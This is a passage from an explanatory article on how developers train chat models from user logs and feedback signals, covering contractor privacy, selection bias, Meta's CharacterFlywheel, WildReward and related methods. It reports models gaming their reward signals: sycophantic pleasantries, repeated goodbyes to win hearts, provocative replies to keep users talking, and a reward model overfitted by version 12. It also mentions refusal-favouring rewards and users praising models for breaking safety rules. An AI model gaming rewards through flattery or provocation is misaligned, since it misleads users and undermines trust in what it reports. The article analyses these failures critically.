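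Much of this work involves real users' chats. Cox reported in September 2026, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT prompts, including whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the replies. According to the documents, the contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human.

These contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it told Cox that sensitive details can still get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that reviewers may also see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI's help pages disclose that contractors may read chats, but a person who works with the prompts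 told Cox that users would not imagine it. Anthropic also uses human reviewers for chats from people who have turned on the relevant setting, and says it removes account identifiers first.

Four contractors for Meta, hired through the companies Outlier and Alignerr, told *Business Insider* that they had repeatedly seen users' names, phone numbers and email addresses. *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* (Shibu, 2025) reports that one of them reviewed thousands of chats a week and found personal information in more than half. Users had typed some of this information themselves, and Meta had placed some of it beside the chat. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company limits what contractors see, but allows them to see certain personal information for projects on personalisation (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private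 information*).

Four workers' accounts are too few to show how common this was across Meta. They also seem to conflict with Nie and colleagues' description of a pipeline that keeps identifiable information away from annotators, although the workers may have been on different projects.

Images are even harder to anonymize. In February 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that workers in Kenya were reviewing footage from Meta's smart glasses to train its AI. The footage came from users who had agreed to share data, but Fortune (2026) quotes a worker who had seen people undressing or using the toilet and doubted they knew they were being recorded. About two months later, Meta ended its contract with the workers' employer, Sama, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026).

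### An invented example: one million conversations

The table below shows how many of a million conversations remain after each step of a selection process like this. All the figures are invented. The last two columns show how many of the remaining conversations are about health and how many are in Hindi, each as a number and as a share.

| Step | Conversations left | About health | In Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
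| Full log | 1,000,000 | 60,000 (6.0%) | 20,000 (2.0%) |
| Remove chats without permission | 700,000 | 35,000 (5.0%) | 18,200 (2.6%) |
| Remove broken chats and duplicates | 500,000 | 27,500 (5.5%) | 13,000 (2.6%) |
| Remove unsafe chats and those with many personal details | 400,000 | 14,000 (3.5%) | 10,000 (2.5%) |
| Thin out similar requests | 80,000 | 2,400 (3.0%) | 3,200 (4.0%) |
| Apply quotas | 40,000 | 1,200 (3.0%) | 2,000 (5.0%) |

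The training set contains 4% of the log, but a Hindi conversation had a 10% chance of being included and a health conversation only 2%. The share of health conversations was halved unintentionally. Users moved some of them into temporary chats, the privacy filter removed many that contained dates of birth and doctors' names, and the diversity step removed some of the rest because so many concerned the same few medical complaints. The share of Hindi conversations rose first because the excluded business accounts wrote mostly in English, then because Hindi requests were more varied, and finally because the developer had set a 5% quota for Hindi.

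Human review can shift the balance again. Suppose annotators rate 4,000 of the 40,000 conversations, and a reward model trained on their ratings scores the rest. If no annotator reads Hindi, the Hindi conversations stay in the training set, but the model that scores them was trained only on ratings of conversations in other languages.

The developer can detect such shifts by comparing the mix of conversations before and after each step, provided it tracks the affected group. It could then use another quota to raise the share of health conversations, but it would have to fill that quota from chats that passed the privacy filter, which are likely to be less personal.

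## Reading user behaviour as a judgement of the response

After selecting conversations, a developer still has to work out which responses were good. Annotators can rate only a small sample, so developers also try to infer judgements from what users did. This is difficult because people act for many reasons, which the logs don't record.

### The signals

| Signal | What developers hope it measures | What else could cause it |
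|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart | Approval or disapproval of one response | Politeness, a habit of rating things, anger at a correct refusal |
| Choice between two responses side by side | Which response the user prefers | Length, layout, position on the screen, a hasty pick |
| Asking for a new answer | Dissatisfaction with the first one | Wanting several options, curiosity, a technical error |
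| Keeping or undoing an edit | Whether the edit was useful | A bug nobody has noticed yet, or an edit that was only ever temporary |
| Continuing the conversation | Interest | A failed answer that the user is trying to repair; a satisfied user may simply leave |
| A corrective follow-up | A specific fault in the response | A change of mind, a detail missing from the request, an unusual taste |

The clearest signals tend to be the rarest. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's AI assistant put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. By contrast, a developer can record whether the user continues or leaves after every response, and a coding product such as Cursor can observe what happens to every edit. When a user chooses between two responses shown side by side, both answer the same request at the same moment, so neither the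 topic nor the user's mood can explain the preference. But the user has to read twice as much, so a product can't ask for these comparisons often.

Han and colleagues tested whether reactions are related to longer-term satisfaction. A person whose share of hearted messages on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down. The analysis controlled for how much each person used the assistant on the first day but not for temperament, and cheerful people may both give hearts and return. Ten percentage points is also a very large difference when the average rate is 0.1%.

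Whether a user continues the conversation is a plentiful signal, but it can be a misleading measure of response quality. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used the same 3.1 million bot messages from the BlenderBot deployment to train a separate classifier for each of several signals. The bot then wrote 20 candidate messages at each turn, and the classifier picked the one with the highest score. When the classifier predicted only whether the person would reply, crowdworkers liked the chosen messages no better than the bot's ordinary ones. The share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5%, and of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, presumably because people tend to reply when provoked. When the classifier instead predicted a joyful reply of at least five words, the share of controversial messages fell from 17% to 8.5%,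 and crowdworkers preferred the chosen messages to the ordinary ones by 9.5 points.

### Who votes

Even an unambiguous vote can mislead, because the people who vote differ from those who don't. Suppose a developer shows two responses to 1,000 people each, and response A satisfies 80% of them while response B satisfies 60%. B ends with a compliment, which prompts 6% of its satisfied users to vote up, compared with 2% for A. For both responses, 10% of dissatisfied users vote down. B then gets 36 upvotes and 40 downvotes, while A gets 16 upvotes and 20 downvotes, so B has the higher share of upvotes (47% against 44%) even though it satisfies fewer people.

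| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 800 | 600 |
| Votes up | 16 | 36 |
| Votes down | 20 | 40 |
| Share of votes that are positive | 44% | 47% |

The worse response wins. More data would not help, since the shares would settle at the same values with a million users.

If the developer knew how often satisfied and dissatisfied users vote, it could correct the distortion. For A, dividing 16 upvotes by a voting rate of 2% gives the 800 satisfied users. But the developer can't calculate these rates from the log, which doesn't record whether users who didn't vote were satisfied. It could estimate them by surveying users at random, assuming that people who answer surveys resemble people who ignore them. More crudely, it could compare downvotes per 1,000 users. This correctly ranks A above B here, with 20 against 40, but only because dissatisfied users vote at the same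 rate for both responses. If B's compliment made dissatisfied users less likely to vote down, so that only 4% did, B would receive 16 downvotes and look better again.

Another method reweights votes by topic. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) starts from the observation that dissatisfied users are over-represented among those who leave feedback, and that some topics attract more feedback than others. If topic $c$ accounts for $n_c$ of $N$ conversations and receives $m_c$ votes, of which $y_c$ are positive, the corrected estimate of quality is

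$$\hat q=\sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{y_c}{m_c}.$$

Suppose coding makes up 20% of conversations but 60% of votes, and 50% of coding votes are positive, compared with 90% of other votes. The raw share of positive votes is 66%, but weighting each topic by its share of conversations gives a corrected estimate of 82%. This method assumes that, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to vote. It would not correct the estimate for response A, where the chance of voting depends on satisfaction.

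### Meta's signal models and their biases

Meta trained classifiers to predict how users would react to its chat characters. Nie and colleagues tried five signals: another message within ten minutes, called p(continue), a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback. Given the context $x$ and the response $y$, a classifier produces a number $u(x,y)$, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a probability. The label $s$ is 1 if the user did the thing in question and 0 if not. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

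$$\mathcal{L}=-\big[s\log\sigma(u(x,y))+(1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\big].$$

If the classifier gives a 90% chance that the user will continue, the loss is about 0.11 if the user continues and 2.30 if the user leaves. On average, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often users continue.

So the classifier learns to predict behaviour and can use anything that helps, including features of the context unrelated to the response. A preference model trained on pairs has less opportunity to do this. It compares two responses to the same context, so anything the context adds to both scores cancels out.

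In a small test, the p(continue) and p(thumb up) classifiers agreed well with Meta's main reward model about which versions of the chat model were better. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that make such classifiers easy to exploit.

The first problem is delayed feedback. When a character asks a sensible clarifying question, users rarely reward it. They give the thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows, even if the question made that answer good. The classifier therefore learns to favour long responses over questions.

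Ending bias arises because people tend to give a thumbs-up as they leave, when the conversation is full of thanks and good wishes. The classifier then gives high scores to pleasantries, which Nie and colleagues link to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT (see the later section on GPT-4o). Han and colleagues saw the same pattern with hearts: messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. After they trained a model heavily on predicted hearts, the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. A goodbye should score low on p(continue), so a developer that uses both classifiers may offset some of this bias.

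Rates of positive feedback also differ between tasks. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 3% of messages in romantic role play and 0.5% of generated images. A classifier can then predict feedback quite well by recognising the task, without learning what distinguishes a good image from a bad one.

The remaining bias is confounding by earlier turns. A user may reward a mediocre response because they enjoyed the previous ten, or ignore an excellent one because they were already annoyed. Nie and colleagues found that their classifiers relied too much on the user's earlier mood and too little on the latest response.

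Meta therefore kept p(continue) and p(thumb up) out of RL and used them only as extra scores in rejection sampling. RL would have given the model many more chances to find the classifiers' mistakes.

### WildReward and the follow-up message

A user's next message can contain far more information than a click. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tried to build a reward model from such messages alone. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges, a language model classified 82% of the follow-up messages as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The researchers read 200 of them and found that about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous response.

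Peng and colleagues' pipeline sorts each user follow-up into one of five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and clear satisfaction. It then relabels a neutral message as positive if it is close in meaning to a positive one within two turns, which added 12,310 examples. The researchers had checked this idea on only 20 cases, and it held in 90% of them. The pipeline also corrected 572 labels where users had complained because the model rightly refused a harmful request. Dropping everything still neutral left about 186,000 labelled responses.

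The reward model learns the remaining four levels as an ordered scale from 1 to 4. For each response, it estimates the probability that the user's reaction is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Unlike the pairwise method, this needs only one response to each request, which is all an ordinary log contains.

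The larger version, with 8 billion weights, beat all eight conventional reward models on a test in which the wrong answer is presented more attractively. It chose correctly 69.7% of the time, against 62.8% for the best of the eight. On the older RewardBench it scored 86.0%, lower than seven of them. With the amount of data held constant, reward models did better when the labels came from ten times as many users. Peng and colleagues then used their reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B on its own best- and worst-scored responses, which raised its average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. With a conventional reward model instead, it reached 60.4.

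The 572 corrected refusals are only 0.3% of the data, but without them, the smaller version's accuracy on harmful requests, where refusing is right, fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its accuracy on harmless requests, where answering is right, rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The correction thus made the reward model favour refusals much more in general, including some bad ones. Han and colleagues had the same problem with hearts, since few people give a heart to a refusal. Filtering their data barely helped, and they relied on a separate safety reward instead.

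Some of WildReward's labels also probably don't come from users. When a user's message is unclear, the labelling model's instructions let it judge the response for itself, marking a good one as positive and a poor one as a rejection. In the first sample, about one in 18 messages with clear feedback was positive. In the finished dataset the share is roughly 30%, judging by the number of examples that the first repair added. Much of that increase comes from counting engagement as approval, but some of it may be the labelling model's own opinion. The good benchmark results are therefore weaker evidence for user feedback than they first appear.

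### Useful or noisy?

Two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about follow-up messages. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) studied LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 different models. They divided feedback into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, and asking for clarification. In 300 conversations read by hand, they found 101 instances of feedback, only nine of them praise.

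The researchers' automatic extractor was crude. Of the passages it marked, 43% matched the hand annotation, and it found 58% of the real instances. It still produced about 174,000 examples, with about 15 complaints for each piece of praise. The researchers trained three small models to imitate about 8,400 responses that users had praised, and a human judge preferred the trained models' responses to the original models' in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons.

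That comparison overstates the benefit of training on praised responses, because the starting models had only been pretrained and almost any chat data would have improved them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked this by training the largest model on randomly chosen chats. As judged by GPT-4, it beat the starting model 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the model trained on praised responses. Most of the gain came from training on conversations of any kind, and selecting praised responses added about three percentage points.

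Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used both LMSYS and WildChat and found that the source of the data matters. Many LMSYS users were testing models, and some praised a model for breaking its safety rules, to encourage it to go further. The LMSYS prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than average. In WildChat, where people mostly had real tasks, the prompts that led to praise were the best of all. The amount of feedback found also depends heavily on how feedback is defined. In 34 WildChat conversations, Liu and colleagues found feedback in 30 of the users' second messages, because they counted rephrasings and requests for missing information, whereas Peng and colleagues treated most follow-up questions as neutral.

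Liu and colleagues then trained two models. Vicuna had already learned to chat, while Mistral started from a much lower level. One recipe, KTO, makes praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely. In the others, a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote new responses for the trained model to imitate, with or without seeing the user's complaint. These are the scores with WildChat data, on a test of 80 short two-part questions (MT-Bench) and one of longer real requests (WildBench):

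| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New responses to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New responses where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

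The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Feedback helped Mistral a good deal in both, but it did little for Vicuna, whose case is closer to that of a company improving a finished product. Liu and colleagues also set a harder test and found that using the complaint improved answers to short questions but worsened answers to long, detailed requests. One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

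In a direct reply, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that the language models used as judges are at fault. The study had models revise faulty responses with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, the stronger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without, and the weaker one in 53% and 26%. Where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, another language model compared the two revisions. It preferred the successful one in only 34% of the stronger model's cases and 54% of the weaker model's. Revisions written without feedback more often changed the style, and the judge seems to have favoured those changes.

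This casts some doubt on Liu and colleagues' results, since language models graded both of their tests. But the reply concerns revising a single response and involves no training. Its figures for real conversations also rest on an automatic check of whether the problem was fixed, and that check agreed only weakly with human annotators. The evidence is stronger for responses in which the researchers had inserted errors, where the check agreed closely with annotators and the feedback still helped.

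Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that much feedback shouldn't change the model for everyone. If a person asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the complaint is reasonable, but the next person may want a recipe with bacon. By their filter, only 47.9% of the complaints applied to all users who might ask the same thing. Liu and colleagues did not separate these complaints from the rest, which may partly explain why their models got worse at following detailed requests.

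More basically, bad feedback is hard to filter out automatically because a correction the model doesn't predict may contain information it lacks or may be wrong, and the model can't distinguish the two. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls this the signal-or-noise dilemma. The paper's system compares the model's prediction of what users would want from a response with what they asked for in the logs. It trains the model directly on the feedback when the gap is small. When the gap is large, it trains a separate critic that suggests revisions, so that bad feedback doesn't change how the main model writes its first draft.

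This is cautious, but a large gap shows only that the user and the model disagree. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model picked the repaired response 87.7% of the time when it could have made the repair unaided, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed the feedback. A developer that lets a model filter its own feedback therefore risks discarding the corrections the model could learn the most from.

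## How user data changes the weights between releases

Scores and comparisons have no effect on a model until a training run uses them. The most detailed public account of such training at a large company describes CharacterFlywheel, Meta's process for improving its chat characters. Nie and colleagues built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it, three to six weeks apart. The process starts from Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose Meta model with 70 billion weights. New versions appear to start from that model again rather than from their predecessor, so mainly the conversations, annotators' judgements and the reward models trained on them carry over.

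### Training the reward model

Meta's main reward model learns from pairs of responses that annotators have compared. Its training uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. This is the formula given earlier for the probability that people prefer one response to another, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

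$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is small when the chosen response has a much higher score than the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong.

Suppose a user tells a gruff football coach character that their team lost. One reply asks what went wrong in the second half, and the other says "OMG, that's tough!" The annotator chooses the question, but the reward model scores it 0.4 and the exclamation 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 31%, and the loss is 1.17. Training raises the question's score and lowers the exclamation's. If the two scores eventually swap, the probability rises to 69% and the loss falls to 0.37. The gradient on the scores is proportional to the probability the model gives the rejected reply, which falls from 69% to 31%, so training concentrates on the pairs the model still ranks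 incorrectly.

Since only the difference matters, a score isn't necessarily comparable with scores from another conversation.

Reward models also go out of date quickly. Meta trained one on data up to 23 September 2024. On test pairs from logged chats, it agreed with annotators 72.5% of the time for its latest batch, but only 56% to 58% of the time for the next three batches. For pairs from annotators' own live chats with the characters, its accuracy on those later batches was 50% to 51%, no better than guessing. Adding each new batch to the training data restored most of the accuracy without harming performance on older batches, so Meta updates the reward model in each cycle.

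### Choosing responses to imitate

Meta next uses rejection sampling to build SFT examples. For each conversation from recent traffic, the program picks a suitable model and keeps its highest-scoring reply only if the score reaches a fixed threshold. If four replies score 0.3, 1.9, 1.1 and −0.4 and the threshold is 1.5, the reply that scored 1.9 becomes a training example. If the threshold were 2, the program would keep none of them.

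In this procedure, users mainly supply the situations, and models write the replies. Meta deploys only the version with 70 billion weights because it is cheaper to run, but it trains versions with 405 billion weights in parallel and adds them to the pool of candidates. The released model therefore learns partly by imitating a larger one, which would help even if the users' conversations had no special value.

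Meta rebuilds this dataset for every version. The dataset combines the replies with others from internal test chats, safety examples, examples of using tools such as image generation, and targeted fixes for known failures. It also includes the examples that Llama 3.1 was trained on, to protect general skills.

Imitating selected responses may seem quite different from RL, but Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, prove that it is a special case of it. In a basic RL method called REINFORCE, each response $y$ changes the weights in the direction

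$$R\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x),$$

where $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes the response more likely and $R$ is its reward. If accepted responses get a reward of 1 and rejected ones get 0, the rejected ones drop out, and what remains is SFT on the accepted ones.

Corrêa and colleagues had a small model attempt 1,000 puzzles in each of three planning domains, then trained it on the solutions that a program marked correct. After five rounds, it solved about three times as many puzzles in two domains and five times as many in the third, although it was tested on the same puzzles used in training. Whoever selects the training examples is setting a reward, even if nobody has written one down. If users select them by sharing or keeping the outputs they like, the developer may not know what it is rewarding.

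### DPO as a small patch

SFT shows the model what to do but not what to avoid. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on both responses in a pair, and it needs no separate reward model. It compares the model in training, $\pi$, with a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

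This is the Bradley-Terry loss, but each response's score is how much more likely it has become since training began, scaled by $\beta$. The loss falls as the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

DPO's weakness is that its preference pairs are usually fixed in advance, so they often aren't on-policy. Peng and colleagues got almost no improvement from DPO when they sampled the responses once before training. The gains they reported for Llama 3.1 8B came from online DPO, which keeps generating new responses as the model changes.

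After SFT, Meta runs standard DPO on a small set of preference pairs about safety and image generation, plus some pairs from Llama 3.1. Nie and colleagues use it to fix urgent safety and style problems, and rely mainly on RL to raise engagement.

### Online RL and the penalty for drifting

In the RL stage, the model receives a real conversation that ends with a user's message. It writes several replies, which the user never sees, and the reward model scores them. Meta first trained on the replies with online DPO, then switched to a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which makes replies that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. In an A/B test, the GRPO model had 1.5% higher engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly people use the characters. Nie and colleagues think it did better because it learns from the scores of all the replies.

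A model that only pursued the score would soon find replies that the reward model overrates. Meta's training therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. In simplified form, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

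The first term is the average reward. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more.

Suppose the reference model opens 5% of its replies with a joke, and RL raises that to 40%. If nothing else changes, the divergence is 0.56. With $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.056, so the extra jokes are worthwhile only if they raise the average reward by more than that. At 90% jokes, the penalty would be 0.24. Meta's reference is a running average of earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the model), so it changes slowly as the model trains instead of holding the model to one starting point.

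The penalty limits how much a mistaken reward can change the model, but it can't correct the reward. Version 12 went through this training and still overfitted to its reward model, as a later section describes.

The conversations used in RL also need to be recent. Meta trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on conversations with the latest model and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent conversations had 10.6% higher engagement depth, a measure of how much people use the characters, and 1.6% higher breadth. Nie and colleagues attribute this to on-policy learning, since the earlier turns in recent conversations contain the current model's style and mistakes. But recent conversations also reflect what users currently want to talk about, and the test doesn't separate the two explanations. Either would give a developer a reason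 to collect new logs after each release.

### Why annotators provided the main reward

Although Meta had millions of real interactions, annotators' preferences remained the primary reward throughout. Nie and colleagues found that user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. With annotators, the researchers could control which pairs they saw, what instructions they followed, and how much the responses differed superficially. Consistent guidelines also let the researchers combine judgements from different months. Because of the biases described in the previous section, they used the classifiers that predict user behaviour only to help rank candidates in rejection sampling.

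Han and colleagues, also at Meta, did use a user signal as a reward in RL. Users sent more of the signal, but the assistant's helpfulness score fell. The assistant was trained on rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), plus a reward that predicted whether a user would react with a heart. Giving the heart reward a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts in a live test by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. A weight of 0.3 raised the rate of hearts by 28%, from about 1 to 1.28 per thousand messages, and lowered the helpfulness score by 16%. Both models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

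### What the later versions achieved

Meta compared each new version with the one in use for seven days. Engagement breadth is the share of days on which a person used the characters, averaged over everyone in the group. Engagement depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among those who used them at all. These are the changes for the versions deployed after launch:

| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth |
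|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4%* |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.1%* | −2.9% |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4%* | +5.0% |

\* Not statistically significant.

Nie and colleagues' detailed figures show that six of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, although they summarise the result as seven. Each measure rose in seven versions, but breadth fell at version 8 and depth at version 12. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions.

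Not all the gains came from training on conversations. Version 9 let users ask for images, and in a separate comparison with a text-only version, that feature raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as the version's whole gain. Version 10 began offering images unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call its main source of engagement. The larger gains from version 11 onwards are better evidence for the training process, but these tests compare whole versions and can't isolate the contribution of user data.

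The characters also became better at staying in role. When testers mildly challenged them, the share of replies that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% at version 2 to 5.8% at version 8. Maths and coding were another matter:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 95.1% | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 68.0% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
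| HumanEval (coding) | 80.5% | 77.4% | 76.2% |
| MBPP (coding) | 86.0% | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6% | 79.5% | 84.5% |

General knowledge recovered fully and competition maths recovered partly, but the MBPP coding score fell by 30 points in total. That loss may be acceptable for a character chat app, where few people want working code, but it would be serious for a general assistant.

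Higher engagement also does not necessarily mean that users benefit. Heavier use is some evidence that people enjoy the characters, since they are free to stop chatting. But someone may also send more messages because a character keeps misunderstanding them, or because they are lonely and have stopped calling a friend. Meta's measures do not distinguish between these reasons.

### Rewriting an answer with the user's follow-up

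Meta's main pipeline reduces each judgement to a preference or a score, which discards the user's explanation of what was wrong. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) presents RL from Human Interaction (RLHI), an approach that aims to keep that information.

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle and then complains that the answer doesn't mention how much vinegar to use. The model uses the complaint to rewrite its original answer. DPO then trains the model on this pair of answers to prefer the rewrite, given the original question and a short summary of the user's tastes drawn from their other conversations, but not the complaint. A reward model discards rewrites that score below the original, and further filters remove pairs that seem to come from poor prompts.

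The data came from WildChat. A language model classified 26.5% of user messages as further attempts at the same task with some feedback, and only 1.25% as praise. To avoid training on OpenAI's text, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but had Llama 3.1 8B write new assistant replies. The users were therefore complaining about answers that were no longer in the training data, and some of Llama's answers may not have had the same faults.

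A second variant of RLHI works without user complaints. The model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model given the summary of the user's tastes picks the best and worst for online DPO. The table gives win rates on two tests. In the first, OpenAI's o3 model judged whether a particular WildChat user would prefer the new answer or ChatGPT's original. The second, AlpacaEval 2.0, uses general requests with no user history.

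| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | WildChat users | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New answers written without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites using the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without the user's tastes | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with the user's tastes | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Ten people who judged 50 replies each also preferred the model trained on rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time. However, about 70% of the gain on WildChat users and nearly all of it on AlpacaEval remained when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaint (second row). Filtering mattered more than seeing the complaint. On the WildChat test, training on unfiltered rewrites gained 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 after filtering. Data from 1,268 people also worked better than the same amount from ten.

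Jin and colleagues had no real conversations about maths, so they simulated them. They took 10,000 faulty solutions with errors marked by human annotators and generated user messages, such as a comment that step 3 seemed wrong. Training on the solutions rewritten in response raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users never gave the correct answer, but they always pointed to the first wrong step, which a real person stuck on a problem often couldn't do.

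### Learning from the follow-up without a rewrite

A method from 2026 needs neither a rewrite nor a reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, have the model reread its own response after seeing the user's next message, and measure how its probabilities change. They call this self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). For each token $y_i$ of a response to context $x$, with user follow-up $o$, the training signal is

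$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,o,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})},$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the response before that token. Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model answers yes but adds a sentence, and the user objects. Suppose the objection raises the probability of "yes" from 70% to 90% and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 60% to 10%. The signals are +0.25 for "yes" and −1.79 for the comma, so training keeps the answer and discourages the extra words. If the user had instead changed the subject, the probabilities would hardly have moved, and the model would have learned very little.

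Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback, and separately on 14,000 random ones:

| Benchmark | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
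| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Selected data gives small but consistent gains, which mostly disappear with random data. The method also depends on the model's ability to interpret the complaint. A smaller Qwen model improved by 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but got worse at maths and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that SDPO can't distinguish a fair correction from an attempt to push the model into unsafe behaviour.

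Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) later reported less favourable results in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, after training two models on logs of interactions with simulated users. SDPO raised one model's average score from 49.2 to 49.6 but lowered the other's from 49.8 to 48.7, while SFT and ordinary DPO lowered both. Wang and colleagues also had unstable results with SFT and DPO.

Li and colleagues argue that such methods turn one person's wishes into everyone's default. Their own method splits each follow-up into parts. It adjusts the model's default behaviour based on corrections that any good answer would need. It uses optional wishes, such as an analogy from cooking, to train a separate add-on that learns when to suggest them, and it ignores the rest. This raised the two averages to 55.9 and 53.2. With real users' logs, the second model improved by only about one percentage point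 on new requests from such users. This may be partly because the feedback was clear and specific enough to act on in only 50% of the real tasks, compared with 97% of the simulated ones.

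## Updating a model every few hours

Meta took three to six weeks to produce each version of its chat characters. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, now does this in hours for its own models. It began with Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In March 2026 it announced the same approach, which it calls real-time RL, for Composer, a much larger model that carries out whole tasks.

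### When Tab should stay silent

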